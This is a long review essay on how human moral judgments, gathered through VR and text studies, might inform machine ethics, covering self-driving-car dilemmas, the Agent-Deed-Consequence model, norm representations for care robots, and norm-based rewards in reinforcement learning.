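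The other study used the "mad bomber" dilemma, in which a captured man has planted bombs and will not reveal where. The participant plays a government agent in an interrogation room, with a loudly ticking clock and a table of sharp instruments, and can leave or can torture, imprison or kill the prisoner. In four linked scenarios, the prisoner was first the bomber, then his innocent wife, then the bomber again after he had escaped and plotted another attack, and finally an android.

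Participants chose physical torture three to four times as often in VR as on paper, and a mixture of methods about ten times as often. The difference was greatest when the bomber returned. The share choosing physical torture alone rose from zero on paper to 33% in VR, and the share choosing a mixture rose from 3.3% to 36.6%. Niforatos and colleagues conclude that participants wanted retribution and that VR strengthened this desire.

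This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out others. The scenarios followed a story, so the returning bomber always came after the earlier interrogations, and participants may have become harsher with practice. The researchers acknowledge that some people in VR may have tried several methods out of curiosity, which a room full of instruments encourages in a way that a list of options on a form does not. Torturing a bomber to save hundreds of people is also the utilitarian choice in this dilemma, and the researchers cite the same increase as evidence that VR encourages utilitarian decisions. The recordings don't show whether participants tortured the prisoner to find the bombs or to punish him.

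### How consistent the utilitarian choices are

Pucci and Gagliardi conclude that people in VR generally make utilitarian choices, though how often they do so varies considerably. In most of the trolley experiments they tabulate, between about 80% and 100% of people in VR sacrificed one person to save several. In the footbridge experiments, the figure ranged from 43% to 75%. In a 2025 experiment by Liu, Dai and Cao, however, people in VR made the utilitarian choice only 36% of the time, averaged over both dilemmas.

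In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed a self-driving car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but fewer did so as the risk to the driver rose. Participants were also more likely to save the pedestrians when they believed other people had done so, which suggests that their choices partly reflected what they thought the norm was. Self-sacrifice is less consistent across studies. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a study with 15 participants in which nobody sacrificed themselves.

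Neither alcohol nor training as a paramedic or fire commander significantly changed how often people pushed the man off the bridge, but the trained professionals' heart rates rose less and they felt less regret.

Findings from driving simulations under time pressure are probably weak evidence against the utilitarian trend. In a simulation by Samuel and colleagues (2020), participants had two seconds to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, and only 43% hit the one. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* cites a 2019 simulator study with a similar result (43.75%). But when Samuel's team tested drivers who could avoid the five pedestrians without hitting anyone, only 62.5% did so. The rest are unlikely to have preferred hitting five people to hitting no one. They probably failed to take in the scene or steer in time, so the 43% figure is a poor measure of what drivers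 thought was right.

Researchers also disagree about why people make utilitarian choices. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that people make them when slower reasoning overrides an emotional reaction against doing harm, so strong emotion should make such choices rarer. Fiery Cushman proposes instead that emotion affects how people weigh both the act and its outcome, so a vivid scene might make the outcome count for more. Pucci and Gagliardi cite three VR experiments with conflicting results. More aroused participants made fewer utilitarian choices in one and more in another, while in the third, utilitarian choices came with no rise in arousal.

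The headset may matter less than these experiments suggest, at least in traffic dilemmas. Sütfeld's group compared VR with written versions in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) and found only minor differences. However, *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in more realistic traffic scenes, points out that people's answers to written dilemmas are especially sensitive to wording.

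### Training a machine on these choices

Niforatos and colleagues suggest that VR could supply realistic data for training AI systems to make ethical decisions, but they left the training to future work. Sütfeld and colleagues fitted choice models, and since this is a simple kind of machine learning, their results give some idea of what a trained system would learn.

A machine trained on people's choices in these dilemmas would learn their biases along with their principles. Trained on the Osnabrück choices, it would acquire a slight reluctance to change lanes, which few people would defend as a reason for hitting one person rather than another. Trained on the interrogations, it might learn to torture repeat offenders. Niforatos and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend that designers detect the desire for retribution and, ideally, remove it, but they treat the preference for children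 as something to adapt to the local culture. Designers cannot tell from the data which tendency is a bias and which is a value, so they would have to make that judgment themselves.

The machine also needs a way to turn probabilities into actions. If it copied the human percentages, it would hit the boy about a third of the time when choosing between a boy and a man, apparently at random. If it always spared the one with the higher value, it would hit the man every time, turning people's modest preference for the boy into an absolute rule that many participants did not follow.

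Sütfeld and colleagues had argued that an ethical system for self-driving cars should be based on human decisions in the same situation. In a commentary with the same title as their study, the philosopher Keeling (2017) made the more basic objection that what people do in a crash does not establish what a car ought to do. He added that people think badly under such pressure, whereas engineers can deliberate for as long as they like, and he thought engineers would do better to start from a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

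In *Response* (2018), Sütfeld and colleagues denied that they wanted cars to copy people uncritically. Because each number in their model has a clear meaning, engineers could change a number or delete a factor to comply with the law or a moral theory. For example, they could set the reluctance to change lanes to zero or give every person the same value. This is an advantage over a neural network, where such tendencies would be much harder to find. However, each correction makes the car's behavior depend less on the participants' choices.

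The researchers also defended the choices themselves. Participants who had four seconds agreed with one another so much that the researchers thought their critical thinking could not have broken down. This is only a partial answer, because people can agree without thinking carefully, and most of the agreement was about people, animals and objects. The researchers' criticism of moral theories is stronger. A car that minimised total harm might aim for a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and so punish people for protecting themselves. They therefore want to use observed choices to supply starting values, to help choose between conflicting theories, and to show where a theory leaves out something people care about, such as animals. Whether machines should have to follow common choices at all is a separate question.

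In their 2016 paper, which Science in the Classroom reproduces with annotations as *Driving on autopilot*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan concede that these crash dilemmas may be "exceedingly rare", but they expect them to weigh heavily in public opinion. Some engineers have claimed that a self-driving car could always adjust its speed to avoid facing one. Sütfeld and colleagues reply that such a car would have to drive so cautiously that its owner might switch the system off. They also argue that an event that is very unlikely for one car becomes likely across millions of cars running the same algorithm.

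The reply justifies preparing for a forced choice, but it does not make the data useful for much else. Sütfeld and colleagues count overtaking a cyclist as an ethical decision because it carries a small risk of harm, and such decisions come up constantly in traffic. In their experiment, though, participants always knew they would hit whatever was in their lane. To apply the results to such decisions, engineers would need to know how people weigh, for instance, the near-certain death of a dog against a 5% risk of injuring a person. They could not multiply the fitted values by the risks, because the values measure how consistently people chose, not how bad each outcome would be. The values were closer together when participants had less time to choose, even though the outcomes were the same.

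## Judgments of ordinary driving and the Agent-Deed-Consequence model

Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues study how people judge ordinary driving decisions, such as whether to brake for a yellow light. Drivers make these decisions often, while most never have to choose whom to hit. The researchers hope that self-driving cars will eventually use the results. So far they have published measurements of how people judge human drivers but have not reported training a machine.

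### Why the group moved away from trolley dilemmas

In an NC State release, Dubljević called the usual debate about whether a self-driving car should be selfish or utilitarian "a dangerous oversimplification." Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) develop this criticism in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected almost 40 million decisions about unavoidable crashes. Like other trolley dilemmas, its scenarios leave out the driver's character. They describe the victims' sex, social status and fitness, but Cecchini and colleagues think these details probably bring out people's prejudices.

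They also doubt that people take such cases seriously. Some find trolley dilemmas funny, and choosing between an old woman and an infant on a screen can feel like playing a video game. The virtual-reality experiments on lane choice reduce this problem but still rely on such dilemmas.

Dangerous situations often begin with an ordinary decision. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (2023) gives the example of someone who drives 20 miles an hour over the limit, runs a red light and then must either swerve into traffic or crash. A car trained only on the final moment would learn nothing about the speeding. Small decisions also add up because every car running the same software will make them the same way.

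A self-driving car could avoid most of these mistakes by obeying traffic law, which requires no data on moral judgment. The data would be more useful where people might excuse a violation, such as crossing a solid line to get around a hazard.

### How three judgments combine into one

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which Dubljević and Eric Racine introduced in 2014, divides a moral judgment into judgments of the character or intentions of the person acting (the agent), what the person does (the deed) and what happens as a result (the consequence). *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) describes these judgments as quick and mostly unconscious. The deed corresponds to the deontological side of the trolley debate, the consequence to the utilitarian side, and the agent to virtue ethics, which emphasises character.

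In the model's notation, A, D and C stand for the components and MJ for the overall moral judgment, each with a plus or minus sign. The summary of the group's research grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, applies it to a driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a hazard and so prevents an accident:

[A+], [D−] & [C+] = [MJ+]

The driver meant well and nobody was hurt, so people should find the manoeuvre acceptable overall even though it broke a rule.

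The model's three components can each be good or bad, which makes eight combinations. The model makes a definite prediction for only two of them: people will approve if all three components are good and disapprove if all three are bad. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that people may excuse a bad outcome if the agent and the deed were good, and may forgive a bad character if the deed and the outcome were good. But the notation only records such judgments and can't be used to calculate them. The model's general prediction is only that improving any one component should make the overall judgment more favourable.

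To calculate a judgment, researchers need to know how much each component counts. Cecchini and colleagues at first assumed that the three had similar weights. They recognised that this was a simplification, since a driver who means to hit pedestrians is worse than a careless one, and running a red light may seem worse than ignoring a stop sign. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) recommend giving each component its own weight and a value between 0 and 1.

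Their data show how one might estimate the weights. They asked 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy to read short stories about drivers, and did not use virtual reality. In one story, a parent who is late for the school run approaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. Participants rated how acceptable the parent's conduct was, from 1 to 10, and the averages were as follows.

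| | Speeds up | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Caring parent | 4.59 | 7.77 |

Let *A* be +1 for a caring parent and −1 for an abusive one, and let *D* be +1 for stopping and −1 for speeding up. Apart from rounding, this equation reproduces all four averages:

*rating* = 4.98 + 1.20*A* + 1.24*D* + 0.35*AD*

The first number is the average of the four cells. Replacing an abusive parent with a caring one changes *A* by 2, so it raises the rating by about 2.4 points on average. Stopping raises it by about 2.5, so character and deed counted almost equally in this story. The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of the deed depended on the agent. Stopping raised the caring parent's rating by 3.2 points but the abusive parent's by only 1.8.

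Participants rated the caring parent who sped up above the abusive parent who did the same, but breaking the rule lowered the caring parent's rating more. This complicates the idea that good intentions excuse a bad deed.

The published averages can also be used to roughly check the formula for a good agent, a bad deed and a good consequence. For caring parents, a safe arrival scored about 2.1 points higher than an accident. If the outcome mattered equally whether or not the parent stopped, a caring parent who sped up and arrived safely would score about 5.6, barely above the scale's midpoint of 5.5. An abusive parent who stopped and arrived safely would score about 5, below the midpoint, although Dubljević and colleagues suggested that people might accept that combination. The model does not specify what rating counts as positive, so an engineer would have to choose a threshold before a car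 could use the model.

### Turning the stories into virtual scenes

NC State announced seven animated driving scenarios in 2023, while the paper by Cecchini and colleagues describes six. Each scenario has eight versions, one for every combination of agent, deed and consequence. The researchers made them for desktop video, a room with a 360-degree projection, and a headset. In all three formats, participants watch someone else drive.

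In one scenario, a driver who tends either to help or to harm other road users approaches a stop sign, stops or fails to stop, and then reaches work safely or has a collision. The reason for failing to stop also varies with the driver's character. The harmful driver misses the sign through negligence, while the helpful driver misses it because an animal runs out and forces the car to swerve. If viewers forgive the helpful driver, it may therefore be because of the animal rather than the driver's character.

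Cecchini and colleagues argued that a car should judge other people only as road users, without intruding on their private lives. It could look at their driving style, or receive a signal that the vehicle ahead is an ambulance. Driving style can mislead, though, since someone weaving through traffic may be taking a patient to hospital. In the two scenarios that the group has tested most, viewers learn about character from an abusive parent's treatment of a child or a man's cruelty to a stray dog. A car on the road would rarely have such information, so these scenes may exaggerate how much it could use character in its judgments.

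Over a year, the researchers showed their scenarios to 125 people in headsets or the projection room and revised the scenes in response to their comments. They were 12 high-school students, 80 undergraduates, 17 graduate students and 16 academics. For the main experiment, the researchers planned to recruit thousands of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. These participants would watch desktop videos, which cause less nausea than headsets and can reach people in many countries. Most of the planned data would therefore have come from ordinary screens rather than from VR in the strict sense. The grant summary also lists high-school students, professional philosophers and lay people as groups to test.

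### What philosophers and students thought

The group reported its first large results from the animated scenes in September 2026, in *Goodness behind a wheel*. It recruited 796 ethicists from scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and kept 457 after excluding incomplete or careless responses and suspected bots. Of these, 231 read the school-run story and another about a man driving a cat to the vet, while 226 watched desktop videos of the same events. In a second experiment, which also used no headsets, 146 students with no formal background in moral philosophy watched clips in the projection room, in groups of up to 25, and entered their ratings on tablets.

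The table compares these results with those of the 2025 study. Each figure is the average rating when a component was good minus the average when it was bad, on the scale from 1 to 10. The students' figures are based on what they personally found acceptable.

| Participants | Format | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers, 2025 | text | about +2.1 | +2.7 | +1.1 |
| 231 ethicists, 2026 | text | +1.1 | −1.4 | +2.0 |
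| 226 ethicists, 2026 | desktop video | +3.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| 146 students, 2026 | 360-degree projection | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 |

Character affected ratings in every group, most strongly in the animated versions. Its standardised effect, which is the difference in ratings divided by their spread, was 1.88 for ethicists who watched videos and 1.16 for students. By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large. The students' standardised effects for deed and consequence were only about 0.3.

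The effect of the deed is much less stable. In 2025, philosophers who read the stories cared most about whether the driver obeyed the rule. In 2026, ethicists who read almost the same stories preferred drivers who broke the rule. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that participants may have seen a minor traffic violation as merely a breach of convention, like calling a teacher by her first name. Participants may also have imagined circumstances that justified the violation.

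This instability makes it hard to derive a norm from the ratings. The rating of a whole story mixes the driver's character and luck with the action, so the deed column comes closest to measuring how strongly people demand that drivers obey the rule. Its figures range from +2.7 to −1.4, and both extremes come from scholars reading text. A designer could not use them to reliably place "stop at a yellow light" on the scale of deontic force.

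The outcome had almost no effect on the judgments of ethicists who watched the videos, though one might expect seeing a collision to affect them more than reading about one. The opening scenes of cruelty may have distracted them from the outcome, which may also have mattered less to them because nobody died in the accidents.

The comparison between experts and lay people is also uncertain because the students saw five scenarios instead of two, watched them in a different format and rated 15 clips each, whereas each ethicist rated only two stories or clips. The students distinguished between what they personally found acceptable (5.7 on average) and what was acceptable for society (5.2), while the ethicists' two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

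### Whether moral theories make a difference

The group also asked whether people who favour different moral theories judge drivers differently. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025), Dubljević says that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" and that the researchers can therefore generalise the findings.

The study behind the release gives weaker support for this claim. Pflanzer and colleagues used a questionnaire to sort the philosophers into schools and found no significant difference in how the schools weighed the three components. But only 37 participants counted as deontologists, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference. The labels are also questionable, because the "virtue ethicists" agreed with deontological principles more strongly (5.47 on a seven-point scale) than the "deontologists" did (5.15).

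The generalisation also depends heavily on one story. The model accounted for about 49% of the variation in ratings of the school-run story but only 8% for the cat story. Pflanzer and colleagues excluded the cat story from their later tests.

The 2026 study of ethicists is better evidence that the theories matter little, because it had 142 to 149 people in each school and again found no significant difference. In the projection room, students who favoured deontology unexpectedly rated rule-breaking drivers slightly higher than law-abiding ones. The choice of clips may explain this, because the researchers left out the versions in which all three components were good or all were bad. In the remaining clips, two-thirds of the rule-breakers had good characters and two-thirds of the law-abiding drivers had bad ones. An average that did not correct for this imbalance would make breaking the rules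 look better than it was.

In the 2018 experiments, which used written stories that were not about traffic, people's preferred moral theories did partly affect how much weight they gave to character and consequences. Any agreement between the schools of moral thought may therefore be limited to minor traffic decisions.

### The planned algorithm

In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Dubljević proposed using the model in self-driving cars. According to the summary on Grantome, the project is supposed to end with a prototype ethical algorithm that interacts with people in a high-fidelity traffic simulator. The group's main papers from 2023 to 2026 do not report building or testing such an algorithm. *Goodness behind a wheel* still lists adapting the model to guide a car's decisions as a task for future research.

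The participants knew how each trip ended, but a car has to act before the outcome is clear. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that people may blame an unlucky driver more than a lucky one who took the same risk, which philosophers call moral luck. The ratings, like the choices in the lane experiments, therefore do not show how people would judge a risk before knowing its outcome.

The researchers suggest that a car could display something like good character by braking gently or giving way at intersections. But the car's general character is the same whether it stops or speeds up, so character, which had the largest effect in the animated scenes, might do little to help the car choose between the two unless designers also counted the purpose of the trip, such as taking an injured passenger to hospital.

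The researchers have suggested two further experiments in driving simulators. In one, participants would drive, and the researchers would check whether their decisions follow the same pattern as their judgments. In the other, participants would ride in a simulated car that follows the ADC model, and the researchers would measure how acceptable they found its decisions and how much they trusted it.

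## How a norm is represented so that a robot can plan with it

A robot deciding what to do next needs instructions it can look up while it plans, and some measure of how much each one matters. Ratings of a finished car journey are of little use for this. In 2020, Malle, Rosen and colleagues proposed a format for such instructions, using the example of the hospital robot that fetches Ms. Jones' medication. They also reported two experiments on which norms people associate with a place, and sketched how a robot could weigh those norms against finishing its job quickly.

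### The five parts of a norm

The researchers write a norm *N* as a list of five parts:

*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, *A*, *D*_f, *P*⟩

*S* is the community, *C* is the context and *A* is the action. *D*_f is the deontic force, from −1 to +1, with 0 for an action that people merely permit. *P* is the prevalence, or how widely the community obeys the norm. For the norm that staff should announce themselves, *S* might be the people who work and stay in one hospital, *C* might be bringing medication into a patient's room, and *A* would be announcing oneself. If the hospital demanded this fairly strongly and nine in ten staff did it, *D*_f might be 0.8 (an invented figure) and *P* would be 0.9.

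Force and prevalence need separate entries because they can diverge. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that when a community's norms change, people may keep demanding something that fewer of them do. Nearly everyone may also follow a weak norm because it benefits them. They mention an earlier proposal to store prevalence as the robot's uncertainty about the force. The robot would then have one fewer number to store, but it could not distinguish a norm that many people break from one it has rarely encountered.

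A designer could use ordinary words to set a norm's force. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people agreed on how strong such words are. They placed "called for" below "expected" and "expected" below "required", and they ordered prohibitions from "frowned upon" through "unacceptable" to "forbidden". Malle then chose words whose average ratings clearly differed, which gave five grades of prescription and five of prohibition. If a nurse tells the designer that staff are "expected" to announce themselves, the designer can place that norm roughly on the scale. But a robot that adds forces together has to assume that breaking one norm with a force of 0.8 is as bad as breaking two with a force of 0.4. The ratings do not establish this, because they measure only how strong a word sounds.

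### Asking people to list norms

For the first experiment, Malle, Rosen and colleagues recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk. Both experiments used pictures shown online, not VR.

Each person saw pictures of four scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a cave. For each picture, they had up to 60 seconds to type as many actions as they could. Some listed what one is "supposed to do here" and the others what one is "not allowed to do here". The researchers also assigned a role for each scene, because a waiter and a customer have different norms in the same restaurant. Two assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book".

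The researchers took the ten most common answers for each scene, which gave them 80 prescriptions and 80 prohibitions. Of these, 70 prescriptions (87.5%) but only 37 prohibitions (46%) appeared on just one scene's list. The 37 seems to be a small error, since the paper's count of repeated prohibitions comes to 41, which leaves 39. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) gives 48.8%, which is 39 out of 80, and appears to describe the same data at greater length, with an added group who listed what is permitted.

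People also listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions and agreed on them less. On average, 37% of participants mentioned each leading prescription, and 27% mentioned each leading prohibition. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues suggest that a place brings to mind what to do there, while people think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden action. No beach needs an explicit rule against murder, for example, but some need one against nudity because people might undress there.

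The phrase "not allowed" might have put people at a disadvantage, because negative questions take longer to process. The researchers repeated the experiment using the word "forbidden", with 120 people for each type of norm, and the differences remained. They also asked people to write what each picture brought to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten leading prescriptions matched a leading association, so participants in the main task were probably reporting norms, not just things they associated with restaurants.

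### Asking people to recognise norms

In the second experiment, 100 people saw a picture of a scene followed by 14 actions, one at a time, and pressed a key to indicate whether each was prescribed there (or, in another condition, prohibited). Seven of the actions came from that scene's list in the first experiment, and the rest came from the lists for other scenes.

Participants accepted 92% to 93% of the prescriptions from the scene's own list and about half of those from elsewhere. They were much worse at distinguishing the scene's own prohibitions from borrowed ones. They accepted 70% to 82% of prohibitions, and accepted the scene's own only slightly more often. Participants took about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to accept one of the scene's own prescriptions, but about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds to accept a prohibition from either source.

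Malle, Austerweil and colleagues report a larger version with all eight scenes, which 350 people completed. The results were similar.

| | From the scene's own list | From another scene's list |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions accepted | 95% | 51% |
| Prohibitions accepted | 83% | 68% |
| Time to accept a prescription | 1.09 seconds | 1.33 seconds |
| Time to accept a prohibition | 1.52 seconds | 1.37 seconds |

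The researchers excluded 17 people who had accepted five or fewer of the 28 actions from the scenes' own lists, assuming they had misunderstood or were not cooperating. This slightly raises the figures in the left-hand column. The researchers could not readily explain why people were slower to accept a scene's own prohibitions, and an unfinished follow-up with new scenes found no such difference. The main pattern is more reliable, but none of the eight scenes was chosen for being dangerous, and people on a building site or in an operating theatre might think of prohibitions much sooner.

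Malle, Rosen and colleagues conclude that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because people will think of them immediately and expect the robot to comply. This is sensible, but it would be risky to treat prohibitions as less important just because people are slow to mention them. If Malle's explanation is right, people leave out some prohibitions because nobody around them would think of doing what those prohibitions forbid, but a robot might.

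The experiments also don't measure everything in the five-part definition. The researchers use the share of people who accept a norm to estimate its prevalence, but this share measures how many people think the norm applies, not how many obey it. For example, nearly everyone might agree that people should wash their hands in a public restroom, yet some do not. Participants also did not rate the force of each norm. The researchers propose combining the two tasks with the graded words, for example by asking people to list everything that is "required" in a scene and then everything that is "suggested". For a nursing robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people concerned.

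### The starting norm base

The researchers call the robot's first collection of norms the starting norm base, because people are supposed to correct it later in the norm-learning game. They picture it as a cube whose three dimensions are contexts, actions and deontic forces. Each filled cell is one norm:

*C*_i ↦ *D*_f(*A*_j)

This means that in context *i*, action *j* has force *D*_f. Since an action has only one force in a given context, the same information fits in a flat table. Here is part of one for the hospital, with norms from the paper and invented forces.

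| Context | Be quiet | Announce yourself | Answer the patient | Get the chief physician's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a painkiller | | | | +1.0 |
| Patient's room | +0.5 | | | |
| Patient's room, delivering medication | +0.5 | +0.8 | | |
| Patient's room, patient asks a question | +0.5 | | +0.6 | |

Each row is what the researchers call a norm set. Once the robot has recognised its context, it consults only the row for that context. Malle, Bello and Scheutz warn that a robot would otherwise soon have far too much to compute, because it would have to compare every step it considered with every norm it knew.

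The table needs no column for the community, because the whole table belongs to one hospital. It also has no column for prevalence, and the 2020 paper does not use prevalence in planning. A robot using this table would therefore treat a rule that everyone follows the same as one that most people ignore, if people demanded both equally strongly.

The blank cells are also a weakness, because the robot treats an action without an entry as irrelevant to the context. The researchers based this on their finding that people thought of a small and fairly distinctive set of norms for each scene. But when people only had to recognise norms, they accepted about half of the prescriptions taken from other scenes. Many norms that nobody lists for a place may still apply there, so a norm base built only from people's lists would probably have too many blanks.

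### Markov decision processes

The robot still has to turn its norms into a plan. Malle, Rosen and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a task that someone carries out step by step. It consists of:

- states, such as standing outside Ms. Jones' door with her medication;
- actions, such as knocking or going in;
- transition probabilities, written Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which give the chance of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*;
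- rewards, written *R*_a(*s*, *s′*), which are numbers attached to those transitions.

A policy assigns an action to every state, and the planner looks for the policy that earns the most total reward. If the designer gives the robot ten points for delivering the medication and subtracts one for every minute, the planner will look for the fastest reliable route. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. In reinforcement learning, a machine finds a good policy by trying actions and observing the rewards.

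Malle and his co-authors think this framework handles norms badly because the robot values an action only for the state it leads to. If a polite delivery and a blunt one both leave the medication on the bedside table, they earn the same reward. A designer could treat a happier patient as a different state, but then the robot would need to represent Ms. Jones' feelings and the designer would need to decide how much reward they should earn. A person can follow the norm of politeness without working any of this out.

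The objection is partly too strong. The reward *R*_a(*s*, *s′*) already depends on the action, so a designer could subtract points for bluntness. Deciding how many points to subtract is harder.

The researchers argue that efficiency and the value of following a norm have no obvious common unit. Engineers can measure the reward for efficiency in minutes or kilowatt-hours, which stay the same over time. The value of following a norm is often symbolic and can change when people reconsider it, and a robot may never have seen the norm benefit anyone. To combine the two in one reward function, engineers would have to decide how many kilowatt-hours an act of courtesy is worth, and they have no obvious way to measure that.

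Unless designers add further distinctions, a robot that learns from a reward function also cannot tell one patient's preference from a rule of the whole hospital, although the definition of a norm separates the two. Because norms preserve customs, a robot may need to consider what people did in the past, which a Markov decision process leaves out. Adding that history to the description of each state would enormously increase the number of states.

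Some engineers instead use norms to remove from the plan every state in which the robot would break one. This works only if the robot can predict the results of its actions. Otherwise, it may freeze or make mistakes. A norm that prescribes an action can still guide it. For example, the robot can announce itself at the door without predicting what will happen next, on the assumption that the community had a reason for the norm.

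### Deontic force as a common scale

The researchers propose treating efficiency as a norm instead of converting norms into rewards. "Be efficient" might have a force of 0.3, which makes it a mild prescription, and the community would decide how it compares with being polite or stopping to answer a question. The robot then looks for a plan that reaches its goal while breaking as few norms as possible, and it tries hardest to avoid breaking strong ones.

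The paper contains no formula for this. The simplest version adds up the strengths of the norms that a plan breaks:

*cost*(plan) = sum of |*D*_f| over all the norms it breaks

The vertical bars remove the minus sign, so that breaking a prohibition of −0.8 costs the same as neglecting a prescription of +0.8.

Suppose the robot reaches Ms. Jones' room with her medication and she asks it a question. Here are its options, with the invented forces from the table and the paper's 0.3 for efficiency.

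| Plan | Norms broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go in silently, leave the medication and go | announce yourself (0.8), answer (0.6) | 1.4 |
| Announce itself, deliver and go | be quiet (0.5), answer (0.6) | 1.1 |
| Announce itself, deliver and answer | be quiet (0.5), be efficient (0.3) | 0.8 |

The robot announces itself and answers the question. If the ward were short of staff and the hospital raised "be efficient" to 0.7, that plan's penalty would be 1.2, and the robot would leave without answering. The hospital could change the robot's behavior this way without retraining it.

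The robot gets no points for obeying a norm. At any moment it is obeying countless prohibitions, such as not crashing into each object around it, so points for compliance would accumulate without limit. Points for following prescriptions would also encourage needless repetition, because a robot that earned 0.8 points each time it announced itself could raise its score by continuing to do so.

Penalizing the robot for breaking "be quiet" may seem odd when it was right to speak. The researchers mention that such conflicts can also be settled by describing the context more precisely. If the hospital's norm is really "be quiet in a patient's room unless you are delivering medication or answering a question", the robot doesn't break the noise norm by speaking, and the best plan has a penalty of only 0.3. Refining the context is better when people would see no violation at all, while a penalty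 is better when they would regret the violation but accept it, as in the researchers' example of telling a lie to save a life.

A more serious weakness of simple addition is that several weaker norms can together outweigh a required one. Suppose Ms. Jones needs a painkiller and the chief physician is away. If the robot took one without permission, it would incur a penalty of 1.0, the maximum for any single norm. Waiting might break "be efficient" (0.3), "deliver medication on time" (0.5) and "do not leave a patient in pain" (0.6) (two more of these forces are invented). These penalties add up to 1.4, so the robot would take the painkiller. A hospital that calls the physician's permission "required" presumably does not want the robot to do this.

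The researchers suggest giving the robot a hard threshold, such as a force of 0.5, for deciding when to consult a supervisor before it trades one norm against another. As they word it, the robot would consult when the force is below the threshold, but the painkiller example suggests that it should ask before breaking norms above it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz also describe an algorithm that assigns a larger penalty the longer a violation lasts, which would let a robot distinguish being a minute late from being an hour late.

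### Deontic logic

Deontic logic is a much older way to represent norms. It adds symbols for obligation and prohibition to ordinary logic. If O(*A*) means that *A* is obligatory, then O(not *A*) means that *A* is forbidden. Given a set of norms and some facts, a program can prove which actions are acceptable, and engineers can check its reasoning. Unlike adding up costs, this approach could let them verify, for instance, that no combination of circumstances permits the robot to take a painkiller without authorisation.

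Context is hard to express in this logic. A norm could be written as *C* → O(*A*), or "if the context is *C*, then *A* is obligatory", but Malle, Bello and Scheutz note that the standard logical reading of the arrow has unattractive properties for reasoning about norms. One familiar difficulty is that adding facts can never cancel a conclusion. If being in a patient's room makes silence obligatory, then silence is still obligatory when the robot brings medication. If another norm required the robot to announce itself when bringing medication, it could not meet both obligations. Malle, Bello and Scheutz prefer to write a norm as a relation between an action and a context, 𝔻(*A*, *C*), with a graded value, so that each context can have its own instruction.

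The BOID framework, named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, extends deontic logic to resolve conflicts between what an agent wants and what it ought to do. Critics of deontic logic object that designers seem to have to write down every norm in advance, which leaves no room for learning. Critics of reinforcement learning, including Scheutz, have argued that its usual algorithms are too limited to learn moral norms unless designers add explicit symbols for obligation. The norm base is a compromise between the two approaches, since it stores norms explicitly but lets people add to them and adjust their forces. It would still need some logic of time, because many hospital norms concern order, such as getting permission before picking up the painkiller.

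### Turning norms into rewards

A year before Malle's group argued against converting norms into rewards, Stevan Tomic and two colleagues at Örebro University in Sweden had trained simulated robots in this way, with a program that derives the rewards from norms. Their starting point was the idea of an institution, which Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, used as a formal way to represent social norms so that robots can plan appropriate behaviour. An institution such as a shop has roles (buyer), actions (pay), objects or places (goods, a till) and norms that connect them. "A buyer must pay at the till" becomes:

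mustAt((Buyer, Pay, PayPlace))

None of these words refers to a particular robot or shop. A separate list, which the researchers call a grounding, specifies that in this shop the buyer is a robot named Robby, the goods are a battery, and paying means a wireless transfer.

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) used reinforcement learning to teach Robby to buy the battery in a rendered simulation with no people in it. Robby had to pick up the right item, then pay at the till. As Robby moved, a program checked its whole history against each norm and classified the norm as fulfilled, violated or, if neither had happened yet, neutral. Robby earned one point for fulfilling every norm and lost a ten-thousandth of a point at each step to discourage delay.

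This was enough in a shop with three items. With 13 items, only one of ten training runs succeeded, because Robby rarely completed the whole sequence by chance and got no feedback for doing part of it. The researchers then cut Robby's input from 162 numbers to 39 by giving it full information about whatever counted as goods or a till and only the presence of other objects. After this change, almost all the runs succeeded.

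Feedback on individual norms also helped. The researchers made the task harder by requiring Robby to leave through the door after paying, which brought the number of norms to five. Robby earned a fifth of a point for each norm it fulfilled, plus the full point for completing the set. With partial rewards, a robot that broke the rule about order by paying before it picked anything up could still collect points for the remaining norms and learn to repeat the mistake. To prevent this, the researchers either stopped all further partial rewards after a violation or restarted the episode immediately. Restarting worked slightly better, and combining the partial rewards with the simplified input produced the best results.

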